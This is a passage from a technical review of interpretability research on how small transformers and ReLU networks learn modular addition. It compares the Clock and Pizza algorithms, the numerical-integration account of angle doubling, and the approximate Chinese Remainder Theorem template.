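With one circle, Model A's overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the midpoint account predicts for near-opposite inputs. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With the six largest components, enough for three circles, Model A reached 91.4 percent and Model B 100 percent. In a footnote, Zhong and colleagues report 99.7 percent accuracy for Model A's three main circles, and they don't explain the difference from 91.4 percent. It may arise because deleting the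 accompanying circles leaves the rest of the embedding table in place, whereas keeping six components removes everything else.

They then compared the logits of each isolated circle in Model A with the two formulas, over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza formula explained 99.18, 99.18 and 99.28 percent of the variance for the three circles, and the Clock formula explained 75.41, 75.62 and 75.38 percent. The Clock formula scores this high because both formulas contain the term cos w(a+b−c). It would explain about 81 percent of the variance of a circle that followed the Pizza formula perfectly, so 75 percent is about what one would expect on a Pizza network. The 99 percent is therefore good evidence for the Pizza.

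Model B's isolated circles did not fully match the Clock formula. The formula makes the logit of the correct answer constant, but in Model B it varied with a + b. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step, which scores the candidate answers, becomes imperfect when the other circles are missing.

Besides examining gradients and logits, Zhong and colleagues traced the doubling step through the weights of one network, a plain ReLU network with two hidden layers that adds the embeddings of a and b at the start. Its embedding table and final matrix contain matching circles, and most hidden neurons contribute to only one circle. The second layer's ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100 percent and slightly lowered the loss, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷.

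That left a single layer of ReLUs to explain, and 44 of its neurons were used for the first circle. Zhong and colleagues wrote out the weights and biases of all 44, fed in the point (cos t, sin t), and found that the weighted sum closely follows 8 cos(2t + 2), so these neurons double the angle. The check covers only points at distance 1 from the centre. Zhong and colleagues extend it to midpoints nearer the centre by scaling, but this would be exact only if the neurons had no biases, and theirs range from 0.085 to 0.273.

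### Varying the attention

Model A and Model B are two extremes of one design, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1−α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and the attention rate α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is ordinary, as in Model B. They trained one-layer networks of width 128 (the length of the embedding vectors) at random attention rates, then also varied the width between 32 and 512.

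At low attention rates the networks resembled Model A on both measurements, and at high rates they resembled Model B. The attention rate at which this change occurred rose almost linearly with width. Zhong and colleagues explain this as competition between the two mechanisms. Extra width gives the neurons longer vectors to work with, but an attention weight is still a single number, so a wider network needs a higher attention rate before the Clock dominates.

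If that is right, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with full attention. Zhong and colleagues tried width 1024 at α = 1 and, after several attempts, got a network with distance irrelevance 0.156 and gradient symmetricity 0.995. Such networks therefore exist, so ordinary attention does not always produce a Clock, but this result doesn't show how common they are. A similar pattern appeared early in the training of an ordinary-attention network and then faded.

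The boundary between Clocks and Pizzas depends partly on the thresholds chosen. Zhong and colleagues fitted it by counting a run as a Pizza when its gradient symmetricity exceeded 98 percent or, for the other measurement, when its distance irrelevance fell below 0.6. They describe the transition as sharp in their introduction, but they also suggest that its gradual change may be a sign of hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. They do not analyze how a hybrid works internally.

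Zhong and colleagues also trained ReLU networks without attention. Among those with one hidden layer, networks that added the two embeddings gave different results from networks that concatenated them. The concatenating networks mostly had high distance irrelevance, like Model B, though their logit patterns did not quite match the Clock's. The Pizza pattern thus seems to depend on whether a network adds the inputs before its first nonlinearity, and constant attention is one way to add them.

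### Networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza in only a minority of the networks they trained. They selected networks by a score called circularity, with a cut-off of 99.5 percent. To calculate it, they found the share of each of the embedding table's first four principal components that the best single frequency accounts for, and averaged the four shares. Models A and B scored about 99.8 percent.

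Of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34.31 percent passed. The share was lower for deeper networks, at 9.95 percent for two layers, 11.55 percent for three and 6.08 percent for four. In some of the rejected networks, the first component of the embeddings formed a line, and in others the first three formed a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for future work, so their results don't show that small transformers always learn either a Clock or a Pizza.

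The two thirds of networks that fail the test do not necessarily use a third algorithm. If a network has two circles of nearly equal size, its principal components can mix the two frequencies, and a component that mixes them equally scores 50 percent. Such a network could fail the test while still working with circles. The score measures whether the embeddings look tidy along four particular directions and does not directly measure what the neurons do with them.

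### A definition by outputs

Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in a network's outputs, "rather than the actual computation circuits". They did so because a cos(w(a−b)/2) factor appears whenever a network adds the embeddings, whichever neurons it then uses to double the angle. This follows from their proof that any linear combination of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that is symmetric in a and b equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times a function of a + b.

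That choice made it possible to sort trained networks automatically without interpreting their weights. But the factor passes through a ReLU unchanged only if it multiplies the neuron's whole input, since ReLU(r·x) equals r·ReLU(x) for any positive r. If the input also includes a bias or a second frequency, the outputs can lose the pattern even though the network still works from midpoints.

Yip and colleagues came across such a case. They trained constant-attention transformers mod 59, a design that should produce Pizzas, and fitted both formulas to the logits of their main example. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula 86 percent. By the output definition this network is a Clock, although it can only add its embeddings. (In their summary of the earlier work, Yip and colleagues give the attention rate the wrong way round, with 0 for ordinary attention.)

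Yip and colleagues resolved the puzzle by splitting each ReLU into two halves, since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The logits from the absolute-value half fit the Pizza formula at 99 percent and the Clock formula at 85 percent. The other half passes on the neuron's input, which contains a weaker signal at twice the neuron's main frequency. That signal adds a multiple of −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c) to the logits, the same term that Zhong and colleagues had derived for the accompanying circles. It strengthens the near-opposite pairs and evens out the logits. In the earlier illustration, adding this term at a quarter of the main term's weight raises the variance explained by the Clock formula from 81 to about 95 percent. Across 151 networks with different random seeds, they found that the second-strongest frequency was double the main one in roughly 84 percent of neurons.

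A difference in training may explain why Model A kept its Pizza outputs. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay removes the accompanying circles, as Zhong and colleagues suspected, the weaker setting would leave more of them. The output test's label could then depend on weight decay, even when the main mechanism is the same.

The two metrics also separate architectures less well on a larger sample. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports both for many more networks and computes gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. Plain networks that add the embeddings were at one extreme and those that place them side by side were at the other, while transformers with constant and ordinary attention overlapped in between. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds of transformer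 better than distance irrelevance, but neither separated them every time. The study also finds that neurons in ordinary-attention networks respond most strongly when a and b are close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. In the original weight files of both Model A and Model B, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency form a disc, as they would if both networks worked from midpoints, and the study concludes that the two run the same algorithm.

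## How a ReLU layer doubles an angle: the numerical-integration account

Zhong and colleagues only partly explained the middle step of the Pizza. They plotted the summed output of 44 neurons and showed that these neurons double the angle, but they did not explain why the neurons' particular weights do so.

In a workshop paper, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) set out to explain why. Their poster reprinted the 44 neurons under the label "Brute-force". In the longer paper that followed, they object that a list of a layer's outputs on all its inputs is no explanation, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes. They judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to check a claim about the layer. Their networks have 3,481 pairs of inputs, and each weight matrix of the ReLU layer has 512 × 128 entries, so multiplying every pair through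 one of these matrices takes about 228 million multiplications. Someone who understands the layer should be able to bound its errors with a much shorter calculation.

### One neuron, one rectangle

For a pair a, b, the neurons of one frequency receive a midpoint in the direction t = w(a+b)/2, at a signed distance m = cos(w(a−b)/2) from the centre. They have to convert the angle t into 2t.

A neuron's two input weights for that circle amount to a length r and an angle φ, its phase. Its pre-activation is r · m · cos(t − φ). Leave m aside for a moment and suppose that the neuron's effect on each answer c is proportional to cos(wc − 2φ), a wave that peaks at twice the neuron's own phase. If there were infinitely many such neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle, their total would be an integral. For the cosine coordinate (c = 0) it is

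∫ ReLU[cos(t − φ)] · cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos 2t,

where φ runs over a full turn. The proof takes three steps:

1. Write θ for φ − t. The integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ + 2t), and the limits can stay the same because everything repeats after a full turn.
2. Expand cos(2θ + 2t) as cos 2t · cos 2θ − sin 2t · sin 2θ. ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ, while sin 2θ changes sign, so the sine part cancels.
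3. What remains is cos 2t times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, since the ReLU is zero elsewhere. That integral equals 2/3.

With cos(wc − 2φ) in place of cos 2φ, the same steps give (2/3) cos w(a+b−c), which is the score the network needs.

A layer has finitely many neurons, so its sum only approximates the integral, as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase sets the position, the sizes of its input and output weights together set the width, and the value of the integrand at that phase sets the height.

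The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t is a small case of this sum, with four evenly spaced neurons for the cosine coordinate and four more for the sine. In the earlier example of 10 + 3 mod 12, the midpoint lies at 15° and the doubled angle should be 30°. Eight neurons give 27.4° and sixteen give 30.3°. An earlier write-up, *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, treats the ReLU as a slightly inaccurate substitute for squaring, which solves the task exactly. With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes the integral and the ReLU is exact too, so the error comes from having a finite number.

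### Where the distance factor comes from

The distance m multiplies the pre-activation of every neuron on the circle equally. If m is positive, it passes through the ReLU and comes out in front of the sum. If m is negative, each neuron behaves as if its phase were φ + π, because −cos(t − φ) = cos(t − φ − π). Doubling that phase gives 2φ + 2π, which is the same output wave as before, so the integral doesn't change. Either way the total is proportional to

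|m| · cos w(a+b−c),

which is the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues thus derived the factor that defines the Pizza, absolute value included, from the doubled phases.

The derivation also shows which functions can double an angle, because replacing the ReLU with another function changes only the integral in step 3. The integral is positive for x², so squaring works, but it is zero for x and x³, so neither can double an angle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports supporting results from a test that the account could easily have failed. Its ReLU networks, trained on addition mod 23, had also learned doubled phases, and the researchers swapped the ReLU for other functions after training. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential. It fell to 4.1 percent with x and 3.6 percent with x³, about what guessing among 23 answers would give.

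### Fitting the neurons to the sum

Yip and colleagues studied one of their networks in detail, which uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. They took the Fourier transform of each neuron's input and output weights and rewrote the results as sizes and phases. Four patterns emerged:

- A single frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variance in most neurons' pre-activations, and for more than 98 percent in most neurons' output weights.
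- A neuron's main input frequency is almost always its main output frequency, so the 512 neurons divide into four groups.
- The output phase is almost exactly double the input phase. For frequency 12, the straight-line fit has an R² above 0.99.
- The phases cover the whole circle. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049.

The numbers that Zhong and colleagues printed already contain the doubled phase. If their 44 neurons follow the same rule, a neuron with input size r and phase φ should have an output weight near r · cos(2φ + 2), where the 2 matches the offset in their fitted curve, 8 cos(2t + 2). Four of the neurons show how close the printed weights are to this prediction.

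| Input weights | Phase | Size r | r · cos(2φ + 2) | Printed output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530, −1.135 | −65° | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.326 |
| −0.478, −1.072 | −114° | 1.17 | −0.47 | −0.458 |
| −1.580, 0.000 | 180° | 1.58 | −0.66 | −0.709 |
| 1.038, 0.905 | 41° | 1.38 | −1.32 | −1.346 |

The evidence for evenly spread phases is weaker than the evidence for doubling. The gaps between phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about what randomly scattered points would give. Yet the sum's measured error at this frequency is 5 percent, while about 116 neurons with random phases and equal weights would typically give an error of around 30 percent. Training has probably balanced the phases and weights against each other in a way that the gaps don't reveal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* offers a better measure, the average of the sines and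 cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ across a group of neurons. In its networks all these averages are close to zero.

The same paper explains why training doubles the phase. A neuron of phase φ responds most to pairs in which a and b lie near the angle φ, and the sums of those pairs lie near 2φ. Training strengthens the neuron's effect on the answers that are right when it is active, so its output wave turns towards 2φ. The paper proves this for networks that square their inputs and start from small weights with one frequency per neuron. For ReLU networks, it shows only that once the phase has doubled, further training at that frequency strengthens the wave without turning it.

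Yip and colleagues repeated these checks on all 151 of their networks to see how typical their main network was. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons failed to match. Of the 100, 78 also had an R² above 0.9 for phase doubling at every key frequency. About half of the networks therefore pass both checks, and the others may partly fit the account.

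### The error, measured and guaranteed

Yip and colleagues computed the error of the finite sum by brute force for every input, then derived an upper bound on it without running any inputs. The curve under the rectangles never has a slope steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so the gap between a rectangle's top and the curve is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes a single pass over the neurons once their phases and widths are known. A second term in the bound allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases. The table gives the error and the bound as percentages of the integral's average size.

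| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error computed on all inputs | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Guaranteed limit on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

An error limit below 100 percent improves on a formula that sets the layer's output to zero, which would have an error of 100 percent. The 100 matching networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these, the measured errors were all below 0.1, compared with an average size of 0.85 for the integral. The median guaranteed limit on the integration error for those 295 was 0.40.

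These limits are much too loose to prove that the network adds correctly. On a circle of 59 points, the right answer's score exceeds its neighbour's by only 0.6 percent, so a guarantee that allows an error of 48 percent cannot separate them. Checking all 3,481 sums by brute force settles the question exactly. The limits are useful instead as a test of the explanation. They depend only on the phases and widths, and if those had nothing to do with how the layer works, there would be no reason for the limits to fall below 100 percent in network after network.

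### From a description to a recipe

The phase rule can be used to build a new layer, unlike a list of one layer's outputs. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* describes a network for addition mod 113 with separate weights for a and b, so each neuron has two input phases. After training, each neuron's output phase is close to the sum of its input phases. The paper also describes a network built without training, in which neurons have random frequencies and input phases, and the rule sets their output phases. This network was more than 95 percent accurate with 256 neurons and perfect with 512. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for any odd prime, the probability that such a network answers correctly tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

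These constructions are good evidence that the rule is sufficient, but they don't show that a network must approximate each integral well. With 512 neurons spread over 56 frequencies, each circle gets about nine, far too few for an accurate sum, so the errors on different circles must largely cancel. The weights don't have to be cosines either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) calculates the corresponding average for neurons with square-wave weights, which take only the values 1 and −1, and the right answer again has the highest expected score. The evidence that trained networks use the cosine integral therefore comes from their measured weights.

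### What remains unexplained

Yip and colleagues attribute the gap between 5 percent and 70 percent to their own incomplete understanding of the sum. The rectangles overstate the area where they are crowded together and understate it where they are sparse, so neighbouring errors partly cancel. The researchers could not find a fast way to account for this cancellation.

Their limit also covers only the |x|/2 half of each ReLU at the neuron's main frequency. The x/2 half, which passes on the weaker double-frequency signal, contributes nothing to the integral. (An appendix to the paper swaps the integrals for the two halves.) Because the x/2 half is linear, a 59 × 59 table can record it as the column for a plus the column for b. The limit ignores the neurons' biases. It also ignores the path that bypasses the neurons, which accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance in the logits in most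 of the networks. Yip and colleagues found no pattern in the phases for the fourth-strongest frequency in each neuron. They outline how to turn the account into a guarantee for the whole network but do not carry this out.

All 151 networks have constant attention. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, attention does part of the multiplying before the ReLU layer, so applying the integral to that network would require further evidence.

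## The claim that Clock and Pizza networks run one algorithm

Yip and colleagues tested their integral only on networks with constant attention, not on the ordinary transformers that Zhong and colleagues labelled Clocks. Two papers by overlapping teams argue that one account covers both kinds of network. McCracken and colleagues propose that plain ReLU networks and transformers with either kind of attention all follow one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* goes further and denies that the Clock occurs in trained networks.

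The claim that one template covers both Clocks and Pizzas needs a separate test from the claim that the networks don't run two different algorithms. A template can be loose enough to cover both even if the algorithms differ. The second claim is about what particular networks do, so measurements can refute it.

### Renumbering the inputs

McCracken and colleagues describe a hidden neuron by what it receives before the ReLU. Their "simple neuron" receives one cosine in a plus one cosine in b, both at the same frequency f:

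cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the phases for the two inputs. The neuron's effect on each answer c is a third cosine at that frequency, with phase φ + ψ. If φ and ψ are equal, this is the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues measured.

Nanda and colleagues fitted their neurons' outputs with a formula that also contains products of sines and cosines, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs with a plain sum. The two fits are mostly compatible, because a ReLU turns a plain sum into a mixture that includes products. *On the geometry and topology of representations* nevertheless treats the difference as a disagreement.

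Neurons of different frequencies look unrelated until their inputs are renumbered. Model A, the constant-attention transformer of Zhong and colleagues, has a group of neurons at frequency 15 mod 59 (the circle they listed as frequency 44, run in the opposite direction). Since 15 · 4 = 60, which is 1 mod 59, adding 4 to a number moves it one place round this circle. The cosine of a neuron centred on 0 is 0.994 at the number 4 but −0.999 at 2. If 4 is relabelled 1, 8 is relabelled 2, and so on through the multiples of 4, the cosine completes one cycle over the inputs instead of 15. McCracken and colleagues renumbered the inputs this way for neurons from a plain ReLU network, Model A and Model B (the ordinary transformer), and the neurons from all three traced the same single wave.

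An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on such a circle. For example, at frequency 15 mod 59, the run of five centred on 0 is 51, 55, 0, 4, 8. The name is easiest to understand when the frequency shares a factor with the modulus n. At frequency 11 mod 66, the numbers 0, 6, 12, ..., 60 all land on the same point of the circle, so each neuron of that frequency responds to them identically, and they form a coset in the strict sense. Mod 67, the same numbers land on neighbouring points instead, and the neuron's response falls off gradually from one to the next.

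### From the exact theorem to an approximate one

The ordinary Chinese Remainder Theorem replaces a sum mod 91 with a sum mod 7 and a sum mod 13, which works because 91 = 7 · 13 and the two factors have no common divisor. To add 57 and 44:

- Mod 7, the remainders are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The answer must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on up to 87.
- Mod 13, the remainders are 5 and 5, which add up to 10. The answer must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

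Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. (The paper's main text misprints the 13 in its version of this example as a 3. Its appendix has the right number.)

A network can find the number on both lists by adding cosines. At frequency 7, the score cos(2π · 7(c − 10)/91) equals 1 for exactly the seven numbers on the second list, and at frequency 13 the score equals 1 for the thirteen on the first. No such lists exist mod 89, because 89 is prime, but the same two frequencies still give usable scores. The table compares the summed scores, using 57 + 44 = 12 mod 89.

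| Modulus | Candidate answer | Score at frequency 7 | Score at frequency 13 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 10 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 24 | 0.885 | 1 | 1.885 |
| 91 | 23 | 1 | 0.623 | 1.623 |
| 89 | 12 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 89 | 25 | 0.990 | 0.805 | 1.795 |
| 89 | 50 | 0.998 | −0.950 | 0.048 |

Mod 89, the number 50 is next to the right answer on the frequency-7 circle but nearly opposite it on the frequency-13 circle, so its total is far below the right answer's. The best wrong answer is 0.205 below the right one, compared with 0.115 mod 91, where the cosets are exact. With these cosines, exact cosets give no advantage in margin.

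McCracken and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. It uses a number of random frequencies that grows like log n. Each frequency has cosine neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer, and the output layer adds up the results.

Their estimate of how many frequencies a network needs has an explicit formula. Suppose the network should give the right answer a lead of at least δm, where m is the number of frequencies, and should do so with probability ρ. Then m must exceed

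(2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = 1/2 this comes to ln n, which is 4.1 for n = 59, 4.5 for n = 91 and 4.7 for n = 113, about the numbers that trained networks use. The paper states the result as a theorem, but the argument replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which always overstates the lead, and an appendix calls the calculation a heuristic, so it is better to treat the result as a good estimate than as a guarantee.

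The estimate is also weak evidence that Clocks and Pizzas share a mechanism. It assumes only that the logits are a sum of terms cos w(a+b−c), one per frequency, which was already part of the Clock account in 2023. A network would need about log n frequencies however it computed those logits.

### How well simple neurons describe trained networks

The extensive evidence for the template is therefore mostly evidence for simple neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures and four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons, all on addition mod 59. In narrow networks, many neurons' inputs contained a small second frequency, but as width grew, a single frequency fitted the inputs increasingly well.

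They then varied depth from one to four layers, along with the learning rate and weight decay, and trained ten networks at each setting. They replaced each network's neurons with the formulas fitted to them and counted a setting as a success only if all ten networks kept perfect accuracy. A large share of the settings succeeded. In plain ReLU networks, formulas without products were enough in every layer. In transformers, they were enough only in the first ReLU layer, and later layers also needed terms in cos w(a+b). Although this is an intervention, the formulas were fitted to the neurons' recorded activity, so it shows that the fits leave out nothing important but not how the weights produce that activity.

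The number of frequencies a network uses follows a logarithmic curve for both prime and composite moduli n, up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for plain networks. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding table are an exception and use about n/2 frequencies, nearly all there are. Adding either an embedding table or a second layer cuts the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

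Some neurons do not fit the single-algorithm account. In roughly a quarter of runs mod 91, a few neurons mix several frequencies that are multiples of one base frequency. Deleting a whole group of these neurons barely changed the accuracy of the network that McCracken and colleagues examined most closely.

The same network helps explain why some transformers that Zhong and colleagues studied had embeddings that formed looping curves instead of circles, a question they had left open. The network uses frequencies 35, 25, 8 and 42, and plotting two principal components of its embeddings gives a circle if they share a frequency and a loop if they don't. Looping curves can therefore come from the choice of plotting axes. McCracken and colleagues consider the question settled, but the plots they show come from one network, and some of the curves that Zhong and colleagues found may have another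 cause.

The evidence on exact cosets is mixed. On addition mod 66, networks of every architecture learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues call this strong evidence that networks try to do something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On addition mod 91, they trained plain networks from 100,000 random seeds and found no preference for exact cosets. Each frequency turned up about equally often, as it did mod 89. They call this strong evidence that prime and composite moduli lead to the same solution, but the mod 66 and mod 91 results can't support the theory equally well.

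The size of the circles might explain the difference. Mod 66, frequencies 33 and 22 put the numbers on circles of two and three points. The networks that learned these frequencies used far fewer neurons for them, and the fits were better. The smallest circle available mod 91 has seven points, which may be too many to save any neurons. If so, networks tend to learn very small circles, not cosets in general. McCracken and colleagues note that some exact cosets are more common than others mod 66 and leave the reason open.

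### Any cosine neuron passes the coset test

Their central theorem states that simple neurons in the first layer fire on approximate cosets that contain the right answer. The definition puts almost no limit on how many numbers an approximate coset may contain, so the complete set of n numbers qualifies. An ordinary neuron fires on about half of them. For example, a cosine of frequency 15 mod 59, centred on 0, is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers. They concede in an appendix that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, and say this is why most of the paper tests whether neurons are sinusoidal.

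So the theorem names the simple-neuron finding without adding a prediction. The name also overstates the resemblance to the ordinary theorem. That theorem relies on exact cosets, which divide a group into separate blocks, and the blocks containing a and b determine which block contains a + b. Approximate cosets overlap, and adding their elements spreads the results over a wider range. If a and b each lie within three steps of 0, we know only that a + b lies within six.

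A single simple neuron does not test for membership either. For example, if a neuron's phases are both 0, and a and b lie at 0° and 170° on its circle, its input is 1 − 0.985 = 0.015, so it fires weakly. Its output weight for the right answer, at 170°, is −0.985, so its firing lowers that answer's score. The network gets this pair right only because other neurons outweigh this one, as they would in the numerical-integration account.

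An outside study, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, partly supports the claim. It finds that the input weights of its ReLU networks are nearly square waves and that the dominant phases obey the same sum rule. A cosine captures only about 81 percent of the variance of a perfect square wave, so these are not quite simple neurons. But they fit the idea of an approximate coset better than cosines do, because each gives one weight to a continuous half of the circle and the opposite weight to the other half.

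The same study shows that a network can have the phases the template requires without running the algorithm. It trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that the networks got only 0.40 percent of answers right. Idealized networks built from the phases of those networks got 95.8 percent right.

### Equal phases make a disc, independent phases a torus

*On the geometry and topology of representations* asks a sharper question about simple neurons, namely how the phase for a relates to the phase for b. Write θa and θb for the angles of the two inputs on a given circle. If both phases equal φ, the neuron's input is

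(cos θa + cos θb) cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb) sin φ.

Every neuron at that frequency then takes a weighted combination of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points, and only the weights differ between neurons. This sum is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm, and over all pairs of inputs the sums fill a disc.

If the two phases vary independently, the neurons together read four numbers: cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. Plotted in four dimensions, the pairs (a, b) lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the a-coordinates to the b-coordinates projects the torus onto the disc. The paper proves that, with simple neurons and randomly spread phases, the disc and the torus are almost surely the only two cases.

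The difference matters for how the network handles opposite inputs. One can rewrite any simple neuron's input as

2 cos((θa − θb + φ − ψ)/2) · cos((θa + θb + φ + ψ)/2).

The first factor sets how strongly the neuron responds, and it is zero at one distance between a and b. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the factor is zero in all of them when a and b are opposite each other, which is why the Pizza does poorly on those pairs. If φ − ψ varies evenly across neurons, the factor is zero at a different distance in each neuron, so every pair of inputs gets a response from some neurons. Averaged over many such neurons, the logit becomes 0.135 · cos w(a+b−c) per neuron. This is the Pizza's logit with the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| replaced by its average, 2/π.

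That is also exactly the Clock's logit formula, so a network on the torus can produce a Clock's outputs while its neurons receive only sums. The construction in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives each neuron two independent phases, so the paper proves that such networks work.

Real networks fall between the two cases. If the gap between φ and ψ is g, a fraction sin²(g/2) of the variance in the neuron's input lies outside the disc. For a gap of 20°, that is 3 percent. Under the theorem, any cluster with such a gap is a torus, but it would look like a disc on a plot.

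### The original weight files and 703 new networks

The most direct evidence comes from the weight files that Zhong and colleagues published, because using them avoids differences in training. The study took one frequency from each file, 17 for Model A and 21 for Model B, and ran principal component analysis on the inputs of the neurons at that frequency. In both networks the first two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. If the neurons weigh a and b equally, the two phases typically differ by no more than about 11°, or two places on a circle of 59. A plain ReLU network that places the two embeddings side by side gave four components of about 25 percent each, and its points formed a torus.

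This is hard to reconcile with Model B using the Clock algorithm, at least at frequency 21. If attention had already added the angles, the neurons' inputs would lie on a circle and the centre of the disc would be empty.

The study then trained many more networks and recorded, for each neuron, the pair (a, b) that activates it most. Neurons with equal phases peak where a = b. The main text gives a total of 703 networks across four architectures, but two appendices give 703 of each, or 2,812 in total. The appendices are more specific, so the larger number is probably right.

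The researchers compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is close to zero when two samples could have come from the same distribution. The table gives their results for the neurons' peak positions and, from another appendix, their results for the two measurements Zhong and colleagues used to tell Clocks from Pizzas.

| Architectures compared | Peak positions | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
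|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Plain adding network and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Plain adding network and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Side-by-side network and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Side-by-side network and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Plain adding network and side-by-side network | 0.289 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

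(For the peak positions of the two kinds of transformer, a caption in the main text gives 0.0237 where the appendix table has 0.0338. Either number is much smaller than the others in its column.)

The two kinds of transformer have similar peak positions, though the test detects a difference with near certainty. The transformer with ordinary attention is slightly further from the plain adding network than the one with constant attention, and slightly nearer to the side-by-side network. Ordinary attention seems to let neurons separate their two phases slightly, which moves the network a short way from the disc towards the torus.

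The study also covered deeper networks, with 100 seeds for each architecture and depth. It used persistent homology, which counts the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a cloud of points. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow. In the first ReLU layer, the adding network and both transformers mostly gave discs, and the side-by-side network gave a torus. From the second layer on, the side-by-side network gave a circle, and the adding network and the transformers gave discs or circles, with slightly fewer discs under ordinary attention.

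Homology is a coarse tool here. It can show that a circle predicted by a Clock is absent, but two point clouds with the same counts may carry quite different information about a − b. It can also miss small holes. The researchers checked some of the apparent discs among the logits by hand, and each was a ring with a hole too small for the method to find.

### Whether the Clock occurs

The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The theorem alone cannot support this, because it excludes the Clock by assuming simple neurons, whose inputs contain no products of a-terms and b-terms. The evidence has to come from the measurements, and what they refute depends on how one defines the Clock.

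The paper's Clock is a transformer whose attention layer alone computes cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), so the ReLU neurons receive these values already computed. The weight files and the homology results are good evidence against this account. But Nanda and colleagues never claimed that the network that started the debate worked this way. In that network, the ReLU neurons do much of the multiplying. Their account requires the products to be present only after the neurons have acted, so it is compatible with a disc at the neurons' inputs.

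An appendix to the paper also reports some Clock computation in the first layer. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons receive the sum of a simple-neuron part and a part that depends on the full angle w(a+b). The researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity in these networks, too weak to give every neuron such an input.

The attention weights that Nanda and colleagues fitted show where this second part could come from. With the sine terms left out, a head that gives a the weight 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) and b the rest outputs the midpoint of the two points plus

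2α sin²(w(a−b)/2) · (1 − cos w(a+b), −sin w(a+b)).

The bracket holds the coordinates of the full summed angle, which is what a Clock needs. The factor in front is largest when a and b are opposite each other, where the midpoint gives no information about the sum. In the earlier example mod 12, the Pizza's distance factor was 0.259 for 10 + 3 and 0.966 for 1 + 0, while sin²(w(a−b)/2) is 0.933 and 0.067 for the same sums. So even a small α would let ordinary attention compensate for the Pizza's weak signal when a and b are nearly opposite. It is unknown whether Model B does this, because nobody has published its attention weights in this form.

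In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) instead writes that both kinds of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. That fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock never occurs. A first ReLU layer that doubles the midpoint's angle produces cos w(a+b), so later layers receive the signal that the Clock account describes.

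### The older measurements still separate the two transformers

Models A and B scored very differently on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. If the two networks run the same algorithm, the difference in scores must have another cause.

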